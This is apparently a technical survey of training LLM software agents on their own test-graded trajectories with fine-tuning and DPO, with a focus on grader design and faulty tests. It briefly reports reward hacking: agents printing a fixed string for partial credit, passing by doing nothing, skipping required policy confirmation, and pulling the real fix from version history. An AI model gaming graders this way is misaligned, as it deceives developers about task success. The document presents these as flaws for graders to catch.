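# Training LLM agents on their own trajectories with code-graded rewards and offline preference fine-tuning

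## The training loop and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the work they want. Those examples usually come from people or a stronger model, but they can also come from the model itself. In that case, the model attempts many tasks, a program checks each attempt, and the checked attempts become its training data. Software engineering is a natural place to try this because programmers already write automatic tests.

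### One task, from bug report to grade

One example of a task is fixing a bug in an open-source Python project. A user reports that a function crashes on empty input, pastes in the error message and explains what should have happened. The model receives this report and a snapshot of the project's code. It looks for the relevant files, reads a few, edits two of them and stops. A program then runs tests on the edited code. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything that used to work still does. The model has had no access to these tests. The attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

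For *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 817 tasks of this kind from real reports on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Each task has its own container, an isolated software environment in which the project runs. A maths problem needs much less setup, because checking the answer can be as simple as comparing two strings.

An agent is a language model that works in several steps, calling tools and reading the results. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its prompts and tools and runs its actions. Scaffolds differ in how much control they give the model. *Agent-RLVR* uses a simplified version of an existing scaffold, Agentless, with two fixed stages in which the model first finds the place to edit and then writes the repair. Other scaffolds give the model a command line and let it choose what to do next.

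A trajectory (sometimes called a "rollout") is the full record of one attempt. It includes the task, the model's outputs, the tool results and the final state of the code. The grader is the program that scores the trajectory, in this example by running the tests.

One more word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over its next output given everything that has happened so far. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write a trajectory $e$ as an instruction $u$ followed by alternating actions $a$ and observations $o$. Its probability under a policy with weights $\theta$ is

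$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1}).$$

The product runs over the actions only. The environment produces the observations, such as file contents or error messages, so they enter the formula only as conditions on what the model does next. Training on a trajectory means raising or lowering this product.

Because the policy is a distribution, sampling from it twice usually gives two different attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. An agent that solves some task one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% on it and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@16 of about 81%. Benchmark scores rise more slowly as k grows, because they average over many tasks, some of which the agent can't solve. The training method depends on the gap between pass@1 and pass@k. The model can already produce a correct trajectory but rarely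 does, and training on the rare successes should make them common. Da and colleagues, who sample 16 trajectories per task, compare their approach to work that distils pass@k into pass@1.

Developers can use the graded attempts in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning treats a trajectory as an example to imitate and makes each of the model's outputs in it more probable. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning when the examples are the model's own attempts and the developer keeps only those that pass. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the failures. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two trajectories for the same task, one marked chosen because it passed and one marked rejected because it failed. The DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen trajectory relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model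 from before this stage.

### The loop in six steps

Put in order, the procedure runs like this:

1. The agent attempts every task, usually several times, with no help.
2. The grader scores each attempt.
3. For the failures, a teacher writes guidance and the agent tries again. The guidance may be a plan, an explanation of the error or a pointer to the right file. The grader scores the new attempts by the same tests.
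4. The developer fine-tunes the model on a selection of the passing trajectories.
5. The developer pairs passing with failing trajectories and trains the model on the pairs with DPO.
6. The new model goes back to step 1.

Guidance is meant to produce passing attempts on tasks the agent would otherwise always fail. If every attempt at a task fails, there is no example to imitate and no passing attempt to use in a preference pair. A task on which every attempt passes can't provide pairs either, but it still provides examples to imitate. The teacher can be a person, but *Agent-RLVR* used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because human guidance cost too much. The agent receives guidance only during data collection and must work without it after training.

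Fine-tuning comes before DPO partly because the model has to learn the format of the task. The fine-tuned model is also the reference model for step 5.

The sixth step, repeating the loop, matters because training changes the agent. After a round, it makes different mistakes and occasionally passes some tasks it couldn't do before, so pairs from the first round no longer reflect its behavior. In practice, this step is the easiest to skip. Da and colleagues describe their method as iterative but ran a single cycle. Song and colleagues ran two cycles on two of their three benchmarks and one on the third.

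### When the data is sampled, and from what

Offline training uses a fixed set of attempts, sampled before training starts. Online training samples new attempts from the current model at every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) place both on one scale using $s$, the number of weight updates between each time the sampling model receives the latest weights. Fully online training has $s = 1$ and offline training has $s = \infty$. Semi-online training falls between them, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100. The six-step loop is offline within each round, but running it for several rounds makes it semi-online, with a very large $s$.

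The main reason to train offline is to save compute. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) points out that online methods need a continual supply of new samples and scores, which takes more compute as models grow. An offline dataset can be reused for many rounds of training, and a developer can read through it first to check for problems. The drawback is that the result depends heavily on what the dataset contains. Saving compute matters even more for software agents, because every score requires starting a container and running a test suite. With offline training, those jobs can run whenever machines are free.

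People often confuse the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data with the one between online and offline training. On-policy data is sampled from the current model, under the same prompt that it is training on. Data from another model, an older version of the model or a different prompt is off-policy. Offline data can start out on-policy if the model samples its attempts just before training, but it becomes off-policy after the first update. Online training can also be slightly off-policy. In *Tülu 3*, a fully documented open recipe for training language models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran sampling and training at the same time to keep their processors busy, so they always trained on the second-latest batch of samples.

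*Agent-RLVR* mixes on-policy and off-policy trajectories. Da and colleagues label them by model alone, calling those from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model in training, on-policy and those from Claude off-policy. Under the stricter definition, Qwen's own guided attempts are also off-policy, because the prompt contained a hint that won't be there when the model is used. A trajectory that was likely with the hint may be very unlikely without it.

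Algorithms differ in how much off-policy data they tolerate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that scores each attempt against others on the same task, calls for samples from the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the DPO loss makes no assumption about where its pairs came from, so DPO can learn from another model's output. DPO is therefore often used for offline, off-policy work, but the loss doesn't require this, and they also ran DPO fully online.

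### What the name RLVR covers

The source of the reward is separate from the algorithm that uses it. A reward can come from a grader or from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Lanchantin and colleagues used an answer checker for maths problems and a reward model for ordinary chat requests. For each reward source, they trained the same starting model with DPO and with GRPO, and all four combinations were workable.

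The term reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is confusing because it seems to name both the source of the reward and the training algorithm. Lambert and colleagues coined it for a training stage in which a verification function replaced the reward model. The function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their recipe listed DPO separately from RLVR, as an earlier stage with its own preference data.

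Da and colleagues adopted the term RLVR and broadened it. They apply it to any of the usual methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback, including PPO, DPO and GRPO, when a grader or a set of unit tests supplies the reward. Under this definition, DPO on test-graded pairs counts as RLVR.

Plenty of authors draw the line elsewhere. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines RLVR by its tasks, those with objectively verifiable outcomes, but the algorithms it lists are PPO, GRPO and a close relative. All three are policy-gradient methods, which sample attempts and shift the probability of each according to its score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, likewise ties RLVR to PPO and GRPO, and introduces DPO as "Bypassing RL entirely". (The DPO chapter nonetheless sits in the part of the book headed "RL Methods for LLMs".)

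Papers disagree about whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the algorithm as "RL-free", but usage is still split. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, uses DPO as "a widely used offline RL method", while *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as a supervised objective.

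There are reasonable arguments both for and against calling DPO reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the standard reinforcement-learning goal of earning as much reward as possible while staying close to the reference model, so DPO can be seen as another way to reach the same optimum. But standard DPO training only applies a classification loss to preference pairs, without sampling or an explicit reward, and Lanchantin and colleagues observe that no theory guarantees how far a falling DPO loss will raise the expected reward. If reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error, the DPO step doesn't qualify, because all the trials took place earlier.

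Plain supervised fine-tuning is also hard to separate cleanly from reinforcement learning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed that fine-tuning on only the correct samples approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, because a reward of 0 removes the wrong answers' contribution to the gradient. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* describes RLVR as a reweighted form of supervised fine-tuning in which wrong answers update the model in the opposite direction from correct ones.

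It is therefore safest to treat RLVR as the name of a reward source, meaning that a program did the scoring. The term doesn't specify which algorithm used the scores or whether the data was fresh, and results labeled RLVR are hard to compare without knowing both.

### From STaR to Agent-RLVR

The training loop predates its use on LLM agents. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning on a set of questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. Where the model failed, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training, which makes their method an early form of the guided retry. In 2023 Gulcehre and colleagues split the loop into a Grow step, which samples a dataset, and an Improve step, which trains on the better part of it. Several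 Improve steps with a rising quality threshold could follow one Grow step, so they could reuse each computationally intensive round of sampling. They worked on machine translation and scored samples with a learned reward model. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified the scheme and applied it to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. All these methods trained only on the good samples. DPO, also from 2023, added a way to learn from the contrast between a better and a worse answer without first fitting a reward model, though in its original form the preferences came from people.

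In 2024, Song and colleagues applied DPO to agents, using whole trajectories from a simulated web shop, science laboratory and household. They paired the agent's own failures with an expert's successes on the same tasks, and collected new failures after each round. Later that year, Lambert and colleagues named RLVR and made it a regular stage in training a general-purpose model. Their graders checked maths answers and whether responses followed explicit instructions about form, all in single replies without tools. They described the method as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping work, including STaR. In 2025, Da and colleagues combined these approaches for software engineering. Unit tests in real repositories supply the reward, and hints from a teacher turn some failed attempts into passing ones. The model is trained with supervised fine-tuning and then offline DPO, which pairs each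 passing trajectory with an unguided failure on the same task.

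## Building tasks and graders

The grader's scores determine which attempts the model learns to imitate and which become the rejected examples in preference pairs, so grading errors become errors in the training data. For software tasks, developers usually take graders from the history of open-source projects, where programmers have already written tests alongside their fixes.

### From a pull request to a graded task

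Most collections follow the recipe of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. *SWE-bench* started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that maintainers review and may merge) from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files, a sign that the contributor had written tests for the fix.

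Each of these pull requests supplies all the parts of a task. The repository snapshot is the code just before the change, and the agent's instructions are the text of the issue. The contributor's code change becomes the reference fix (often called the gold patch), and their tests become part of the hidden tests.

Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests before and after applying the reference fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they check that the agent solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that the agent broke nothing else. They discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass tests or that failed to install or run. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty.

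Running a project's tests requires a container with the right version of every package the project depends on, and building these containers takes a lot of labor and computing. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects but built working environments for only 11 of the projects. The resulting collection, SWE-Gym, has 2,438 training tasks. Building it took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 CPU core hours, and the containers fill 6 terabytes. None of its projects appear in SWE-bench, so developers can train on SWE-Gym and test on SWE-bench. *SWE-Factory* (2025) uses language-model agents to build the environments. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, the agents produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues at an average of $0.045 each.

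The agent's answer is a patch $p$, a list of lines to add and remove. Let $F$ be the set of fail-to-pass tests and $P$ the set of pass-to-pass tests, and let $s_t(p)$ be 1 if test $t$ passes with the patch in place and 0 if it fails. The usual reward is

$$R(p) = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} s_t(p),$$

which is 1 only if every test passes. A patch that can't be applied to the code also scores 0.

This recipe checks each test suite against only two versions of the code, the original and the reference fix. That shows the reward is attainable, but not whether the tests grade other patches correctly, and an agent's patch will almost always differ from the reference fix.

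### Graders that inspect the final state

Many agents do work that leaves no code to test, such as changing a booking or refunding an order. For these tasks a grader can look at the database afterwards. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent handles customer-service requests from a user played by a language model. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

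where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one expected outcome, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one retail task, the only permitted change to the database is the return of a water bottle, and the agent has to mention two dollar amounts. It can look up whatever it likes along the way and word its messages freely.

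Comparing databases, unlike running tests, counts any unwanted change to the data as a failure, even one nobody anticipated. But it only works if the task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues repeatedly rewrote their instructions to remove ambiguity, running each retail task more than 40 times and inspecting the ones that agents rarely solved. AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email and shopping, is more flexible. According to *ProST* (2025), its grader runs hand-written assertions on the final database, which can leave irrelevant details unchecked.

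Neither approach checks how the agent reached its result. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a single check of the end state doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation. Yao and colleagues give a more serious case, in which the agent processes a return without the confirmation that company policy requires and still scores 1. An agent can also pass by doing nothing, because some of τ-bench's airline requests are impossible under the rules and the right outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent.

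These simulated backends also take a lot of engineering. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AppWorld needed about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months. The paper proposes proxy state-based evaluation, which uses no real database. A written scenario lists the starting facts, the user's goal and the expected final state. Language models simulate the user and the tools. Another model then infers from the conversation and tool calls what the database would contain, and a judge model compares this inferred state with the expected one.

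Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between the judge and human experts. Both experts and the judge gave the same label for whether the agent completed the goal, the question that matters most for training, in 82.7% of a sample of 50 conversations. Some of the shortfall may come from the experts disagreeing with each other. Replacing the default judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the measured success rate of the best agent from 85.8% to 75.8%, and the rates of the other four by 5 to 12 points. The ranking of the five agents didn't change, which is reassuring for a benchmark, but in training data a ten-point shift means that roughly one trajectory in ten, or more, changes from pass to fail.

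Models can also replace tests on software tasks, with a similar loss of accuracy. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read a coding trajectory and predict whether the tests would pass. The model was right on 78% of held-out trajectories but recognized only 64% of the failures, so as a grader it would pass more than a third of failed attempts. Because it learned from test results, it can also pick up the tests' mistakes.

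### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

With an all-or-nothing reward, hard tasks often produce no usable data. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) shows that if each attempt passes with probability $q$, all $G$ attempts in a group get the same score with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. For eight attempts, that's 43% at $q = 0.1$ and 66% at $q = 0.05$. Neither GRPO nor DPO can learn from such a group, because both depend on differences in score.

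The obvious remedy is to reward the fraction of tests that pass. On repository tasks, this breaks down immediately if it counts all the tests. The average SWE-Gym task has 10 fail-to-pass tests out of about 761 in total, so an agent that changes nothing would score around 99%. Mehta and colleagues avoid this by giving partial credit only for the requested behavior, and only if the agent breaks nothing:

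$$R_{\text{gated}}(p) = \prod_{t \in P} s_t(p) \cdot \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{t \in F} s_t(p).$$

A patch that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, and one that satisfies all 12 but fails a single pass-to-pass test scores 0. After Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with this reward on 1,700 expert-written tasks, its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing projects, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. But this was a single training run, with no comparison run using an all-or-nothing reward, so we can't tell how much the partial credit contributed.

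Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on programming-contest and interview problems, changing only the reward. Across four combinations of model and algorithm, the pass-rate reward changed final pass@1 by between −2.2 and +0.3 points, and it lowered pass@16 by about 2 points every time. The reward signal was denser, since nearly half the attempts in informative groups got an intermediate score, but a higher pass rate didn't reliably mean that a program was closer to correct. A brute-force program can pass most of the tests and still need a complete rewrite, while a nearly correct one with a small bug may fail most of them. When no attempt in a group was fully correct, the updates from partly correct attempts pointed in different directions and tended to cancel out.

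*Beyond Binary* (2026) proposes weighting tests by difficulty instead of counting them equally. Li and colleagues tried a version of this, as well as a schedule that started with pass rates and switched to a binary (all-or-nothing) reward. Neither consistently beat using the binary reward throughout. Models can also learn to earn partial credit without trying to solve the problem. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model that received a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without crashing began to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string.

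The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends scoring at the finest level at which the feedback is trustworthy. By that standard, partial credit suits Mehta and colleagues' tasks, where experts wrote each requirement to be graded separately, but not most tasks mined from GitHub, whose tests were never meant to measure progress. All-or-nothing scores are the better default for offline training. With them, a task with no passing attempt yields no preference pair, which wastes compute but does no harm, whereas ranking two failed attempts by the share of tests they pass could teach the model to prefer the one further from a real fix.

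### The audit of SWE-Gym

All this assumes that a patch that passes every test is correct. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked how often that holds in SWE-Gym. They looked for false negatives, which are correct fixes that fail the tests, and false positives, which are wrong patches that pass them.

To find false negatives, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rated whether each assertion, or individual check, in the fail-to-pass tests could fail a correct patch, without seeing how often any agent had solved the task. If either model flagged an assertion, coding agents based on both models each wrote a "witness", a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the flagged detail, and ran the hidden tests on it. A task was marked as having false negatives only if the tests failed a witness that its own model considered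 a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated the case, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions were judged, 1,091 (55%) received a false-negative verdict, meaning that at least one assertion fails some reasonable fix. In about half of these, the tests required behavior that the issue never requested. In others, the tests depended on unspecified interfaces, exact strings or arbitrary design choices. For example, one issue in pandas, a data-analysis library, asks developers to deprecate a feature without saying how to word the warning, but the hidden test requires the original contributor's sentence word for word.

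The errors are most common in the tasks that look hardest. Zhang and colleagues had the open model Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The gap was similar when they counted only verdicts that both auditing models upheld (68% against 13%) and when they used human labels from another project (61% against 21%). So if an agent never passes a task, a faulty test is a more likely explanation than difficulty.

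Their repairs support the same conclusion. Where possible, they added the missing requirement to the issue and left the tests alone. On one task in moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, the issue didn't give the error message that the test required. After they added a sentence with the message, the model went from passing zero of eight attempts to passing seven. On average, repaired tasks gained 2.1 passes out of eight, while unchanged tasks gained none when measured again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks. Including those, the released collection, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks.

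To measure false positives, they checked 1,854 distinct Qwen3.5-9B patches that passed the tests on tasks that had survived the audit. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models labeled it incorrect and a script produced the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patched code. This catches only patches that break something that used to work. Even so, 26.1% of the patches were false positives, and another 37.3% were undetermined. False positives were common at every difficulty level, unlike false negatives.

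Execution makes these verdicts much stronger than a model's opinion. Running a witness proves that a test depends on some detail, but a model still has to judge whether requiring that detail was fair. Two of the researchers therefore labeled a sample without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that the issue and code left the detail open in 33 of 45 flagged assertions, including all 8 from never-solved tasks. Of 15 patches labeled as false positives, one researcher judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. If that small sample is representative, the confirmed share of wrong patches is closer to a fifth than a quarter, not counting the undetermined ones.

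### Whether cleaner labels train better agents

Zhang and colleagues next trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, using three random seeds for each. The original and audited sets each had 77 tasks that the model never solved, and their average pass rates were nearly the same. The filtered set replaced those 77 tasks in the original set with ones the model sometimes solved, a common, low-effort way to clean training data. The fourth set added new tests to the audited set to catch false positives. They measured pass@1 on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, and on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

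| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) | Average gain over base model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points more than training on the originals on the first benchmark, and by 2.7 more on the second. These differences are modest and come from three runs per task set, and on either benchmark alone the two sets' results overlap. But averaged over both benchmarks, every run on the audited tasks gained more than every run on the originals. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks didn't help.

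The pass-rate filter failed because it removed the wrong errors. If the tests reject every reasonable fix, all eight attempts score 0 and GRPO ignores them. The damage comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, because there the reward separates correct patches by a detail the agent couldn't have known. In one group of attempts at the pandas task, all eight added the warning. Two happened to reproduce the expected sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. Dropping never-solved tasks discarded 40% of the faulty tasks in the original set but only 4% of the groups through which faulty tasks affected training. (The filtered set's poor average does depend heavily on one bad run, without which it would have gained 2.3 points, still less than the audited set.)

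Adding tests against false positives made no detectable difference to the trained agent. The new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training. Rewards on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, almost entirely because the grader had become stricter. In the two seeds measured, the agent trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the agent trained without them. Held-out scores changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between seeds. Those scores also come from ordinary tests that accept some wrong patches, so they couldn't have shown whether the agent was writing fewer of them.

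*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got a different result a month earlier. The team started with 21,099 tasks from three other collections, and 17,861 passed the standard check with the original code and reference fix. On 30% of those, a plausible wrong patch written from the issue alone still earned full reward. The team strengthened the tests on 4,889 of these tasks and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them with either the old or the new tests. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests reached at most 55.5%, even after 350 steps.

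The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues picked tasks whose tests were known to be loose and changed the tests on all of them, while Zhang and colleagues changed the tests on about a quarter of theirs. However, most of the *Arctic-SWE* comparisons use a single seed, and in the SWE-Gym experiments different seeds of the same set-up varied by several points. The case for removing false negatives is therefore stronger than the case for adding tests, although stricter tests did no measurable harm in either experiment.

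### What mislabeled attempts do to offline data

Zhang and colleagues tested GRPO, not DPO, so their results don't measure the size of the effect on offline preference training. We can still work out where each error would end up.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a false negative mostly wastes a good example. A false positive is worse, because the model learns to imitate a wrong patch. Both errors are harmful in DPO, since they can put a correct fix on the rejected side of a pair or a wrong fix on the chosen side.

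Take a task whose tests reject some correct fixes, and suppose that 26% of its passing patches are wrong, as in the audit. For the other side, Zhang and colleagues disabled the faulty assertions on 20 sometimes-solved tasks and reran the failed attempts, and 30% of them passed. Treating these two rates as independent gives four kinds of pair:

| Chosen patch | Rejected patch | Share of pairs | What the pair teaches |
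|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 52% | The intended lesson |
| Correct | Correct | 22% | To match an unstated detail |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | To prefer one faulty patch to another |
| Wrong | Correct | 8% | The opposite of the intended lesson |

This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tasks and some of the attempts in the 30% are probably wrong in ways that no test catches. But on a task with both rates, barely half the pairs would teach the model what the developer intended. Without false negatives, about a quarter of the pairs would still have a wrong patch as the chosen response.

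Building preference pairs doesn't screen out these errors. It automatically excludes tasks that the agent never solves, but the same filter did not help GRPO.

Guidance could make faulty tests more harmful. They are most common in never-solved tasks, where they are harmless only as long as every attempt fails, and these are also the tasks on which a teacher gives hints. If the teacher was given the reference fix or the test output, its hint may reveal a detail the tests require but the task doesn't state, and the guided attempt then passes. Pairing that attempt with an unguided failure, as Da and colleagues do, could put a correct fix on the rejected side. The SWE-Gym audit didn't test this, but the risk is a reason to check never-solved tasks before using guidance on them.

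Statistical corrections for noisy labels are unlikely to solve the problem. With human preference data, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO's performance dropped rapidly as the share of reversed labels rose. Roitman describes a fix called robust DPO, which assumes that each pair is reversed at random with a known probability $\epsilon$. If $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ is the DPO loss with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected, the corrected loss for a pair labeled $(w,l)$ is

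$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Test errors are systematic. The pandas test fails every patch that uses its own wording, so sampling more attempts only repeats the mistake. In the table above, only 8% of pairs are reversed. In another 40%, both patches are correct or both are wrong, and the formula has no term for these pairs.

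### Checks to run before training

Most of these faults are detectable before the agent makes its first attempt, and a developer can start with the cheapest checks:

1. Run the tests several times on the untouched code and on the reference fix, with no network access. Discard the task if the results vary, if the reference fix fails or if the untouched code passes. Even in SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues found two tasks that an empty patch passes.
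2. Find out why the fail-to-pass tests failed on the original code. *SWE-Factory* warns about tests that couldn't run at all before the fix, for example because they call a function that didn't exist yet. An agent that gives the function another name will fail them.
3. Remove the answer from the container. The project's version history often includes the real fix, and Liu and colleagues caught an agent using that or similar shortcuts in 19 of 60 trials.
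4. Read the issue with only the information the agent will have. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) found task descriptions that rely on links to outside pages. If the tests require something that neither the issue nor the code reveals, add it to the issue or drop the task.
5. Score a different correct fix and a plausible wrong one, starting with tasks the agent never solves. The full SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. A single model's rating, with no execution, matched the final verdict on 91% to 95% of tasks, so it could serve as a cheap first pass, though no one has yet trained an agent on tasks selected that way.
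6. If the grader inspects a database, run an agent that does nothing and see what it scores. Zhu and colleagues also recommend accepting every final state that a correct run could reach, and checking the parts of the database that should stay the same.
7. If a model does any of the judging, label a sample by hand and measure its accuracy on passing and failing attempts separately. Hu and Chong's overall figure of 78% hid a much weaker result on failures.
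8. Set aside test tasks from other projects, and compare versions of the training data on those. Training reward is no guide, because it depends on the very labels in question. The filtered set in the SWE-Gym experiment had the highest training reward of the four and the smallest average gain.

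## Sampling trajectories from the agent

Once the graders work, the developer can start collecting attempts. Changing most of the settings below after that means running every container again.

### Choosing the scaffold

The safest scaffold for sampling is the one the agent will use after training, because a model learns a scaffold's conventions along with how to do the tasks. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four fine-tuned open models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B solved 52.6% of the tasks in OpenHands, the scaffold that produced its training data. It solved 44.2% in Claude Code and only 8.4% in OpenCode, which couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls. Another model's score fell from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that offers only a command line.

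Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the change in scores between scaffolds to fine-tuning, since the untrained base models' scores varied by fewer points. But the base models had fewer points to lose. Moving from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent cut the base Qwen3-32B's score from 29.0% to 8.0%, a relative loss of 72%, while SWE-Lego lost 29% of its score. On scaffolds other than OpenHands, the fine-tuned models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons. So most of the gain from training carries over to a new scaffold, but the developer may not get all of it.

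Sampling in several scaffolds may help. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in one scaffold can come to rely on it for cues about when to reflect and when to stop. But training on many formats doesn't guarantee similar performance across scaffolds. One of the four models in the *DCAS* test was trained this way, and it scored 50.8% in Claude Code but 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

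### How many attempts to make

If each attempt at a task passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, then among $k$ attempts

$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

$$P(\text{a pass and a failure}) = 1-(1-p)^k-p^k.$$

The first is the probability that the task yields an example to imitate. The second is the probability that it yields a preference pair, which is one minus the probability from Mehta and colleagues that all the scores are the same.

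| Chance of passing, $p$ | Attempts, $k$ | At least one pass | A pass and a failure | No usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 14.9% | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 0.02 | 16 | 27.6% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 57.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Going from 8 to 16 attempts nearly doubles the yield from the hardest tasks but barely changes it for tasks at $p = 0.5$. Reaching a 90% chance of at least one pass takes 22 attempts at $p = 0.1$ and 114 at $p = 0.02$. The second formula is symmetric in $p$ and $1 - p$, so a task the agent solves 98% of the time yields a pair as rarely as one it solves 2% of the time.

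Real collections of tasks yield fewer pairs than the table suggests, because success rates cluster near 0 and 1. If a tenth of the tasks always pass and the rest always fail, the average $p$ is 0.1 but there are no pairs. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had two teacher models make 3 to 12 attempts at each of about 27,700 issues, and most issues were either always solved or never solved. In SWE-Gym, the teachers solved 1,068 of 2,438 issues at least once.

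They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on passing trajectories from issues with mixed outcomes. It scored 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on a random sample of all the passing trajectories. Issues that the teachers never solved have no passing trajectories, so the difference must come from leaving out the issues they always solved.

It therefore makes sense to sample more attempts for some tasks than for others. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, adapts the number of attempts to the agent's success on each task. A simple version samples one attempt at a time and stops once there is at least one pass and one failure. For a task with pass rate $p$, this takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts on average, which is 3 at $p = 0.5$, about 10 at 0.1 and 50 at 0.02.

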